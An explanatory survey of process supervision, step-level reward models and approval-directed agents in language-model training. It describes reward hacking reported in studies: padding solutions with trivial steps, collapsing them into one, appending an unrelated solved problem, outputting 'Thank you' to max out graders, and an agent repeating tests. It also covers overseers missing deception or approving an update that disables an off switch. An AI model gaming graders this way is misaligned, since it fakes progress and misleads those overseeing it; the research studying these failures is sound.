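The case for process supervision depends mostly on the claim that people can divide up long tasks. This is plausible for a literature review, where someone can check separately whether each study was a randomised trial and whether it answers the question. It is less plausible for work where only experts, or nobody yet, can recognise a good step. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole on the final result had outperformed systems made of separately designed parts. They expected the same pressure towards training whole systems in other fields.

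Lightman and colleagues describe process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. If so, developers have a commercial reason to use it. But the evidence comes from problems with answers that a program can check, and the argument is about tasks where that isn't possible.

The conclusion is also too strong, because a judgment of a step is another measure that a system can learn to exploit. Uesato and colleagues make a narrower claim about actions that change what users will like in future. If users rate each action separately, the happier ratings that follow such a change don't add to the reward for the action that caused it. Training therefore doesn't encourage the action for that reason, although the action can still change what users like. This works only if the ratings don't depend on later outcomes and training doesn't credit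 an action with later ratings.

Uesato and colleagues point out that when the steps are written reasoning, the text may not match the computation inside the network, so a supervisor can approve every line without approving how the model reached its answer.

### DeepSeek's two positions

The DeepMind and OpenAI papers report research experiments and don't describe how either company trains its products. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published more direct evidence by describing how it trained models that it released.

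*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to reason using only two rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. A program checked mathematical answers against known ones and ran code against tests. The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

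DeepSeek had also tried process reward models in its early work, and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- Training against a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining the reward model takes more computing and complicates the process.

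DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but thought the advantage too small to justify the extra computing these models needed in large-scale training. It gave no figures for its attempts and said they didn't prove the approach unworkable. The concern about reward hacking also applied to learned outcome reward models, which DeepSeek avoided for reasoning tasks as well.

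DeepSeek still rewarded how its models reasoned. It rewarded the later DeepSeek-R1 model for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language, because R1-Zero had often mixed languages. This reward slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read. A learned safety model scored both the reasoning and the final response.

Ten months later, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) returned to using a learned model to judge reasoning. They argued that rewarding final answers is flawed because a model can reach the right answer through faulty logic, and because a request for a proof often has no final answer to check. Models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs written by others.

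Their *verifier* reads a whole proof, lists its faults and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The list of faults resembles process supervision, but the reward is a single score for the finished work, which avoids having to define a step. Proofs are also unusual because the reasoning is itself the result, so a reader who can follow the whole proof has no hidden outcome left to measure.

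Experts first scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned reward for matching their scores. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues added a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. By the meta-verifier's ratings, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

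The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment, from 0 to 1, then its reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

provided that it uses the required format. With m = 1, a correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns 1. A proof with a fatal flaw earns 0.24 if the model admits the flaw and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. For a proof with minor errors, admitting them earns 0.62 and claiming perfection earns at most 0.50. Honesty always pays for a given proof, but improving the proof pays more.

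As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues therefore ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any reported faults. They used the results as labels to train the next verifier, and in the last two rounds these labels replaced human ones entirely. When checked, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

With heavy computation at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

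### Step scores as a fallback

Outcome rewards have a weakness on hard problems, even when a program can check the answer. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all the answers in a group of 8 will be wrong with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when every answer in the group is wrong. Each step then receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in that answer. To get the advantages, the method subtracts the average of these sums over the whole group and divides the result by their standard deviation. If some answers are right and others are wrong, training uses the outcome reward alone.

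They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. These are its average scores over six benchmarks:

| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (standard GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Outcome only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
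| Summed later step scores, on every problem | 21.7% |
| Summed later step scores, only when all answers fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the step scores to failed groups matters much more than how they are combined. Without the restriction, both ways of combining them did worse than training with no step scores. The gain over outcome rewards is smaller. VeriGate beat standard GRPO by 3.0 percentage points and the corrected version by only 1.2. More than two thirds of the 3.0-point gain came from one benchmark. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate beat standard GRPO by 1.6 points. Agrawal and colleagues' headline gains of about 20% and 12% are relative improvements averaged across benchmarks.

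### Agents that act over many turns

An agent that searches the web or operates software may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. *RSPO* (2026) lists several methods that compute step rewards to speed up the training of such agents, and warns that these rewards can conflict with the outcome reward. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) avoids this conflict by using step scores only to decide how to divide the budget of trial runs, while the agent still trains on the original outcome reward.

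Some steps need no learned judge. For example, a program can check whether a tool call has the right form. Bhat (2026) builds a method on such checks in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Bhat excludes tasks such as summarisation, where quality is a matter of judgment, and notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can learn to find wrong steps without being trained on step labels. The judge reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step right or wrong, and predicts whether the solution succeeded. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Its step labels don't affect the reward directly, but checking the steps helps it predict the outcome, so training can reinforce careful checking.

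On ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark where the judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's F1 score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A different 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, scored 56.5. With a model similar to the 4-billion-parameter one, the score rose by 13.9 points when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, but by only 0.7 when it gave labels alone.

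On agent tasks, the same reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Two other models improved by 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. We can't compare the sizes of these gains directly because the two benchmarks measure success differently. However, Fan and colleagues also conclude from the course of training that learning to judge outcomes carries over less to judging steps in agent tasks.

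They explain this with a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(outcome) − H(error) − H(outcome | steps)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the outcome is before the judge reasons, the second depends on how often the judge's prediction is wrong, and the third is how uncertain the outcome would remain if the judge knew which steps were right. Suppose the outcome starts as a coin flip (1 bit) and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, which makes the second term 0.47. In mathematics, correct steps nearly guarantee a correct answer, so the third term might be 0.1, and the reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. In an agent task, the third term might be 0.6, which puts the bound below zero, so the judge could predict outcomes just as well without learning anything about the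 steps.

This can happen in mathematics too if the judge learns a shortcut. One older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly improved at predicting whether solutions were correct, but its score for finding the wrong step peaked early and then fell. In agent tasks, there may be no wrong step to find. Fan and colleagues note that agents often fail because they leave out an action, gather too little evidence or explore without making progress, and that each action they took may look reasonable by itself.

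## How models exploit rewards for individual steps

DeepSeek gave reward hacking as one reason for dropping process reward models, but published no measurements of it. Other researchers have since measured it, mostly on mathematics problems, where they can train a model without using the known answers and then use those answers to check the effect of the training.

### Splitting, merging and adding steps

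Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, built a judge that needs neither human step labels nor known answers. They had a language model check each solution 16 times, took a majority vote on every step, and trained the judge on the results. For each step, the judge writes an explanation and marks the step correct or incorrect. It then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the answer. They used the judge to reward a 7-billion-parameter model as it learned mathematics through GRPO.

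One of their rewards combined the verdict (1 or 0) with the share of steps marked correct:

R = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps)

A model can raise the second term without fixing any mistakes. If two of its five steps are wrong and the verdict is no, it earns 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Adding 15 trivial but correct steps raises the share of correct steps to 90% and the reward to 0.36. In training, the reward and the number of steps rose together. Early in training, the model solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps. Later, it took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer, using nine steps for what it had earlier done in two. Rahman and colleagues compared four rewards, and this one led to the lowest accuracy.

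Another reward gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, so a solution could not earn a higher total just by having more steps. The model responded by putting its whole solution into a single step. Training also subtracted the average step reward from every step, which can favor solutions with fewer steps. Without the subtraction, ten correct steps at 0.1 would earn the same total as one correct step at 1. But suppose a group has 16 solutions, 15 with ten correct steps each and one with a single correct step. The average step reward is about 0.106, so after the subtraction each ten-step solution totals about −0.06 and the one-step solution gets about 0.89.

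In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw the same collapse and traced it to subtracting an average at each step. They prevented it by averaging over tokens instead, so the way a model divides its text no longer matters.

A third exploit worked even when Rahman and colleagues rewarded only the final verdict. The model attempted the assigned problem, then added an unrelated problem it could solve. For example, it gave a wrong answer to a question about a walk to a coffee shop, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the judge gave the response full marks. The training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps for two of the three judges tested, while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

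Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward unless the output contained exactly one answer and nothing after it. With that rule, rewarding the verdict alone raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 47.4%, versus 43.9% for a reward based on the known answers. A learned judge can therefore work well as a reward, at least for mathematics and training runs of this length.

Agents can also exploit rewards for tool calls. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent earned reward for making every necessary tool call, with no penalty for extra ones. It made 18.33 calls per question, when the average question needed 3.15. About half the calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of episodes it ran out of calls without answering. Penalising the extra calls fixed this, but to do that the designer has to know the correct list of calls.

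### Taking the lowest score instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues blame much of the trouble on adding step scores together. In one of their examples, a solution begins with three planning steps, which score well, followed by six calculation steps that contain errors. Training with summed scores made the planning more likely and the faulty calculation less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

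They proposed crediting each step with the lowest score still to come. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the return from step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Suppose three steps score 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6. Adding ten harmless restatements at 0.8 each would raise the sum from 1.0 to 9.0 but leave the minimum at −0.6, so padding would not increase a reward based on the minimum.

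Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores | about 30% by step 80, after collapsing at step 25 |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Known answers only | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

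Except for the sum, the trained models' figures are from the best checkpoint of each run. The choice of checkpoint matters for the lowest-score reward because the model began to exploit that reward at step 270. Its step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, so a designer who could not check answers would not know when to stop training.

The later exploit was to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A step's score doesn't depend on whether anything follows it, and a polite phrase contains no error. In the example above, leaving out the third step raises the minimum from −0.6 to 0.8. Using the minimum removes the reward for padding, but a model can still gain by leaving out any step that might be wrong.

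### What graders mistake for good reasoning

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two publicly available graders by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on their scores alone. The problems came from AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. The researchers tracked the model's true accuracy but did not train on it.

The first grading model, Skywork, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so its score after the last step served as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, as the model being trained had learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong.

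The second grader, from the Qwen family, looks for the first mistake, so the researchers used its lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model's entire output was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Like the polite phrases in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, this sentence contains no mistakes because it makes no mathematical claim. In a separate test, removing the question lowered this grader's score by only 0.07 on average, which suggests that its scores depend little on whether a solution addresses the problem.

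To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems from AIME 2025, the average scores were:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the model before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained model | 0.641 |
| From the trained model, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Rewording ordinary solutions lowers the score from a larger version of the same grader by only 0.02 on average, so the 0.169 drop probably reflects something the model learned in training. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so much of the remaining 57% may come from faulty content that the grader scores highly rather than from better reasoning.

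AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, which had little correct reasoning to reinforce and little accuracy to lose. The experiment shows that these scores can rise almost to their maximum without real progress. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to a model that could already solve many of the problems.

### Going through the motions

Some behaviours, such as running tests or checking a result, usually accompany good work. If a grader rewards the behaviours themselves, a model can perform them without serving their usual purpose.

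In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software and carry out other tasks by typing commands. Their system divides each task into stages and rewards the agent for meeting the conditions of each stage. Programs check some conditions and a language model judges the rest. For example, if a condition requires repeated attempts at fixing a fault, the agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without changing the code between runs.

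One remedy is to give each command a second score, which is −1 if the command breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on consecutive repeats or on commands that do nothing, and 0 otherwise. Since this score is never positive, the agent cannot gain reward from it by issuing more commands.

In a short training run on software repair, the agent solved 56.0% of the test tasks with the penalty and 49.4% without it. Compared with the untrained model, repeated commands rose by 66.8% without the penalty and almost disappeared with it.

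But such rules catch only the patterns that somebody has listed. When Cheng and colleagues gave no reward for long, repetitive answers, their model learned to repeat itself in ways that their detector missed. A rule that inspects one command at a time will also miss reward hacking that works only through several steps combined.

Models can also exploit rewards for written criticism. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose the better of two responses and explain its choice, rewarding explanations that resembled a human reviewer's. When the reward depended on how many of the reviewer's points the model covered, the model wrote too many criticisms. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points, but after long training the model began repeating identical criticisms. They then instructed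 the language model that measured the resemblance to check for repetition first.

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) studied an agent that was learning to edit film trailers while a language model scored each of its actions. At first, these scores improved the agent's use of tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, the agent reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its step scores kept rising, but it completed fewer tasks and its finished work scored worse.

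### Remedies that need a visible result

Zhao and colleagues reduced the weight on the step scores to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 training updates, leaving only the reward for the finished work. The average score across all tasks was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on the outcome reward throughout. On the longest tasks, the scores were 0.293 and 0.201. This approach keeps the early benefit of step scores and removes them before the agent exploits them too heavily, but it needs an outcome reward to replace them. Even in this study, that reward came partly from another model's assessment, and on the longest tasks it came entirely from one.

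Other designers make step scores depend on the outcome. Wang, Wang and colleagues reward an explanation only if the model chose the right response. Removing this condition lowered their average score across seven benchmarks only slightly, from 63.4% to 62.8%, but progress stalled or reversed late in training. In *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the outcome determines whether an agent has solved the task, and step scores can only reduce or reverse the credit for faulty actions in successful runs. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) ties step scores to the final result. It reports that with ordinary process reward models, rewards rose as the text became repetitive and accuracy fell, and that its own version did not have this problem.

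Wang, Friedland and colleagues keep the stage scores small relative to the outcome. Let α be 1 if the whole run succeeds and −1 if it fails, and let β be 1 or −1 according to whether the agent met a stage's conditions. Before any penalty, a step in that stage earns

α + 0.5β if the run succeeds, and α + 0.2β if it fails

A step in a failed stage of a successful run therefore earns 0.5, while a step in a completed stage of a failed run earns −0.8. Whatever the stage scores, a step in a failed run earns less than a step in a successful one.

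This protection disappears if every run in a group fails, because GRPO then divides the remaining differences in reward by their standard deviation, which restores them to full size. The same thing always happens on a task whose result nobody can see, because the outcome can't be used to tell runs apart.

Models can exploit penalties too. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, combined an outcome reward with penalties for harmful commands, such as deleting files or dropping a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while the success rate was low and did not clearly change. But when they trained on penalties alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing is the surest way to avoid a penalty. They recommend penalising specific bad actions rather than a lack of progress, and always keeping an outcome reward to make the agent act.

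When the result is hidden, a designer can still use format rules, repetition checks, the lowest step score and averages that don't depend on how a model divides its text. But none of these corrects a grader that prefers the wrong solution. Gating, gradual removal of step scores and penalty-only rewards all need another measure of whether the agent succeeded, and that substitute can make the original exploit possible again. In the room with one mess and one camera, a gate that opens when no mess is in view would also open for a robot that shuts the camera.

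If results can be checked but doing so takes a lot of work, checking a sample may be enough. Cheng and colleagues kept training stable by using known answers for only a tenth of the problems, but this did not help when they summed the step scores. In another run, which used the lowest step score instead of the sum but doubled the weight on the step rewards, training collapsed at training step 365. The model had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so they earned the reward for a correct answer.

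### Why a potential function does not correct the grader

Like the bicycle agent that rode in circles, a model that pads its solutions repeats behavior that earns credit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that "farm" partial credit by restating early steps. Its reward function subtracts 0.3 when a grader detects a loop.

Potential functions remove the incentive for this kind of repetition without a separate penalty. The potential, Φ, is the grader's estimate after each step of the chance that the solution will succeed, and the reward for a step is the change in Φ, without discounting. A step that raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4. Splitting it into four smaller steps still earns 0.4 in total, and a restatement that leaves the estimate unchanged earns nothing. The intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are added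 up, even though the text keeps growing and so never returns to an earlier state.

The total reward is then Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. Every solution to the same problem has the same starting value, so the model learns to raise the grader's final estimate. Tiwari and colleagues used this reward with Skywork, so their result also shows what can happen when a designer uses such a potential without an outcome reward. The model scored above 0.8, but its accuracy was at most 4%.

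Grześ's correction, which sets the potential to zero when an episode ends, would prevent this exploit, but every solution would earn the same total shaping reward. The model would need another reward that distinguishes good solutions from bad ones. If that reward came from a learned judge, shaping would preserve the judge's mistakes.

The shaping theorem restricts how rewards add up over a run, but it allows Φ to take any values. If a fluent but false line raises the grader's estimate from 0.2 to 0.8, the model earns 0.6 for writing that line once, without needing a loop to exploit the error.

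## Approval-directed agents: taking the action an overseer would rate highest

An overseer can rate an action by what it will probably lead to, rather than checking it for mistakes or waiting for the result. This rating is the overseer's *approval*. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed agents that always take the action they predict would get the highest approval.

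### The decision rule

Christiano imagines a person named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length. Arthur then follows this rule:

choose the action a with the highest E[Hugh's rating of a]

A goal-directed agent has a utility function U, which scores whole futures, and follows a different rule:

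choose the action a with the highest E[U(what happens after a)]

A goal-directed agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, predicts only what its overseer, Hugh, would think of each action, so its choices reflect only as much foresight as Hugh has. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when the goal-directed agent would choose moves more likely to win. The two would play identically if Hugh ranked moves by their true action values under the best policy.

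Suppose the robot in the room with one mess and one camera proposes to shut the camera. Hugh knows this would leave the mess on the floor, so he rates it below cleaning. The penalty for messes in view failed here because it depended on the picture taken afterwards, which Hugh doesn't use.

Hugh rarely has to rate an action himself. If Arthur had a system that could answer questions in ordinary language, Arthur could ask it how Hugh would rate each action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. One person could then oversee many agents, and each rating could reflect far more thought than anyone would have time to give it. The ratings could even cover very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next.

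Without such a system, Arthur has to learn from ratings that Hugh actually gives. *Concrete approval-directed agents* (2016) describes a way to limit how many ratings are needed. The agent carries out 99% of its proposals immediately. For the other 1%, a second agent may challenge the proposal. A human operator scores both agents only if there is a challenge, and she can use further approval-directed agents to help her.

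Hugh should give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences, but the size of the ratings matters too, because Arthur is uncertain how Hugh will rate each action. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses.

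Hugh could avoid this by giving crossing a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. He could also make the ratings reflect how bad a collapse would be, and Christiano recommends doing both. With ratings of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −100 for a collapse, the expected rating for crossing falls to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

### Does the designer avoid having to specify a goal?

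A designer who gives an agent a utility function has to say how good every possible future would be. *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), also by Christiano, argues that judging an action is much less demanding. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, the overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given what the agent knows.

The designer can also leave some philosophical questions open, such as how to treat infinite quantities or very small probabilities. A goal-directed agent built on a wrong answer might never correct it, but an approval-directed agent would stop acting on it once the overseer could see that it led to bad actions.

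The designer still has to define "Hugh" and "at length", and Christiano accepts that these problems are as serious for his proposal as for a goal-directed agent. Hugh still has to forecast consequences, since a rating that ignored them would be useless. The designer does not, however, have to write in advance a formula that penalises every trick. If the cleaning robot proposes to cover a mess with something opaque, Hugh can judge the trick then, provided he understands the proposal.

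### Do errors stay mild?

Suppose Hugh is apathetic and only glances at each proposal. Christiano argues that Arthur would then behave carelessly, and that someone would soon notice unless Hugh approved of actions that hid the problem. A goal-directed agent with a careless utility function would pursue the wrong goal with all its ability, and could gain by hiding this from anyone who might correct it.

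This is plausible if Hugh's errors are small or if Arthur considers few actions. With many actions to choose from, Arthur is likely to pick one that Hugh overrates. If Hugh accurately rates 999 actions at 0.9 or below but mistakenly gives one harmful action a 1, Arthur always takes the harmful one. The graders that Tiwari and colleagues tested made errors of this kind, and the models learned to exploit them during training.

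Even so, a mistaken rating does less damage than a mistaken goal. If a mistaken rating leads Arthur to take a harmful action, Arthur has no continuing reason to defend it, because every later action also needs a high rating.

### Does the agent defer to its overseer?

An agent with a goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Arthur, however, shuts down if Hugh would rate shutting down highest, even if Arthur calculates that it could serve Hugh better by continuing. *Abstract approval-direction* gives a more extreme example, in which an agent considers taking its user's brain apart to learn exactly what the user wants. The agent doesn't need a theory of ethics to reject this plan, because it can easily predict that the user would disapprove.

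This deference comes entirely from the ratings, so it covers only actions that Hugh recognises as a threat to his control. He would reject a proposal to disable the off switch, but he might approve a software update that disables it as a side effect.

As a partial safeguard, Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes want Arthur to consult the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh would say. Arthur will then also ask when it wrongly believes it knows.

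### A weak overseer limits the agent

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good its decisions can be. Christiano's main reply is to strengthen Hugh. In the hypothetical rating, Hugh can have powerful computers and many assistants, and one approval-directed agent can help him oversee a more capable successor.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a systematic way to do this, called *amplification*. In amplification, written Amp(M), a person answers a question with help from a model M. M learns to imitate Amp(M), then helps the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In the ideal limit, M would give the same answers as an enormous tree of people who consult one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". An approval-directed agent could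 use the assisted person as its overseer.

This works only if people can break hard questions into easier ones. Hubinger notes that the tree won't solve a problem that takes a flash of insight no set of smaller questions can replace. He also points out that M could become more capable than the assisted person it learned from if it finds a more efficient way to do the same work. Even a stronger overseer could miss deception, since hiding it may be easier than detecting it.

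### The agent may know what the overseer doesn't

Suppose Arthur has a scan showing that the diamond is in box A with 80% probability, but Hugh hasn't seen the scan. Hugh rates both boxes at 0.5, so Arthur has no reason to prefer A. Its knowledge is wasted unless it can pass the scan on to Hugh in a form he can understand.

The overseer may also not know which actions are harmful. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* calls this a serious challenge for approval-directed agents. An overseer may rate many strategies as good when some of them are bad, and the agent may choose among them arbitrarily. If ten software patches look equally good to Hugh, and only Arthur can tell that three of them open a back door, the ratings give Arthur no reason to avoid those three. The problem would disappear if the overseer rated one strategy highest and every substantially different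 strategy lower, but overseers seldom know enough to do that.

Hugh could refuse to approve anything he doesn't understand. He would then lose every action that works for unknown reasons, while a competitor's agent that learned from outcomes could still use those actions. He could instead approve actions because similar ones have turned out well, but then his judgment depends on how somebody measured the earlier results. For example, if Hugh had only ever seen the room through its camera, he would have seen no mess after the robot shut the camera.

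This objection is the most serious one for an overseer with limited sensing. An overseer who rates actions by approval doesn't need to measure the result of each one, but still has to know enough about actions of that kind to predict their results.

### Ratings given in hindsight

Christiano includes hindsight among the resources that could improve Hugh's ratings, but hindsight can also bring back the exploit that approval was supposed to remove. If Hugh looks at the camera picture before rating the robot's last action, the robot benefits from anything that improves the picture. Rating the proposed action before the robot takes it avoids this, because nothing that later happens to the camera can change the rating.

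When Arthur learns from examples, Hugh may enter a rating at any later time, and Arthur tries to predict what he will enter. Christiano warns that someone else might enter ratings too. Expecting those ratings could change Arthur's behaviour before they were entered, and in the worst case, that change would give the person the opportunity to enter them.

### The agent may search for actions that only look good

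Even if Hugh rates a proposal before it is carried out, just looking at it can distort his judgment. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that training on human ratings favours actions that have this effect, and that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

Christiano responds by making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as well. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of Arthur searching for mistakes in Hugh's ratings. An agent built this way could know about a flaw in Hugh's judgment and still not exploit it.

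The reply can't apply to every level of the agent's computation. A computer can't check whether Hugh would approve each time it moves a number from one register to another, because checking would require moving more numbers. Simple rules have to govern the lowest levels, and the designer has to hope that they produce behaviour Hugh would endorse. Christiano thought the most important question for later research was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent without goal-directed parts.

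Modern training makes this harder because it adjusts a neural network's millions or billions of parameters according to ratings of its outputs, and nobody approves the computations that produce them. Christiano first wrote that this kind of training probably couldn't produce an approval-directed agent. He later withdrew that conclusion, but rating outputs is still different from rating the reasoning behind them.

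### Do people's ratings look ahead?

Approval can replace an outcome reward only if people consider the future when they rate an action. Some evidence comes from TAMER, Knox and Stone's method for training agents with human feedback, which predates Christiano's proposal by several years. A person watches the agent and presses keys to reward or punish it. TAMER learns to predict this feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted rating, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

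In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone asked whether agents should instead add up future ratings like ordinary rewards. They expected problems because trainers praise much more than they punish. In earlier experiments with TAMER, 45 of 46 trainers had given more reward than punishment in total, including some whose agents played Tetris very badly. An agent that adds up ratings can therefore collect more reward by walking in circles than by reaching the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise. If a loop yields an average reward of 0.5 per step, repeating it forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, and an infinite amount at 1.

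They first took models of 19 people's feedback on a task in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models produced agents that got the worst possible score, and with 0.99, 18 did. As the discount factor rose, the agents collected more predicted praise but drove worse. However, the 19 people had given this feedback to a myopic agent, and might have rated a far-sighted one differently.

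Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people each trained an agent that used one of five discount factors from the start. The agent had to cross a small grid, which took at least 19 moves. Success declined steadily as the discount factor rose. It differed significantly between discount factors of 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) and between 0 and 0.9, but not between 0 and 0.7. In 35 of the 42 cases, the learned ratings added up to a positive total around at least one loop.

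A myopic agent can follow a 19-move path only if the rating of each move already reflects where the move leads. The success of the agents with a discount factor of 0 is therefore evidence that trainers looked ahead when they rated moves. The failure of the far-sighted agents is weaker evidence, because excess praise would let them collect reward by moving in loops even if trainers never looked ahead. According to Knox and Stone, a drawback of using a discount factor of 0 is that the ratings convey a way of acting but not the goal itself. If something blocks the usual path, the agent can't use the ratings to find another.

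Both experiments used tasks with a goal that ends the episode. The next year, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone returned to agents that value future ratings. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that a designer who wants to match the trainer's discounting can't observe the trainer's discount factor directly. Psychologists and economists have also found that people don't usually discount by a constant factor per step.

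### Feedback as an advantage

Praise may also depend on what the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly by walking through the green, acceptably by taking a long way round, or well by taking the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the long way round. The trainers rated its first step from −50 to 50:

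| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the agent's step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the action's advantage under the agent's current policy. An advantage includes the action's long-term consequences, so this feedback reflects foresight.

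The trainers' ratings match the advantage only roughly. When a dog repeats its usual acceptable behaviour, the advantage is zero, but the trainers clearly disapproved of that behaviour. Their ratings after acceptable and good behaviour did not differ significantly, although the advantage should be lower after good behaviour.

If feedback is an advantage, an agent can learn from it by making each action more likely in proportion to its rating. MacGlashan and colleagues built this into an algorithm called COACH, whose basic update is

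change in θ = α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

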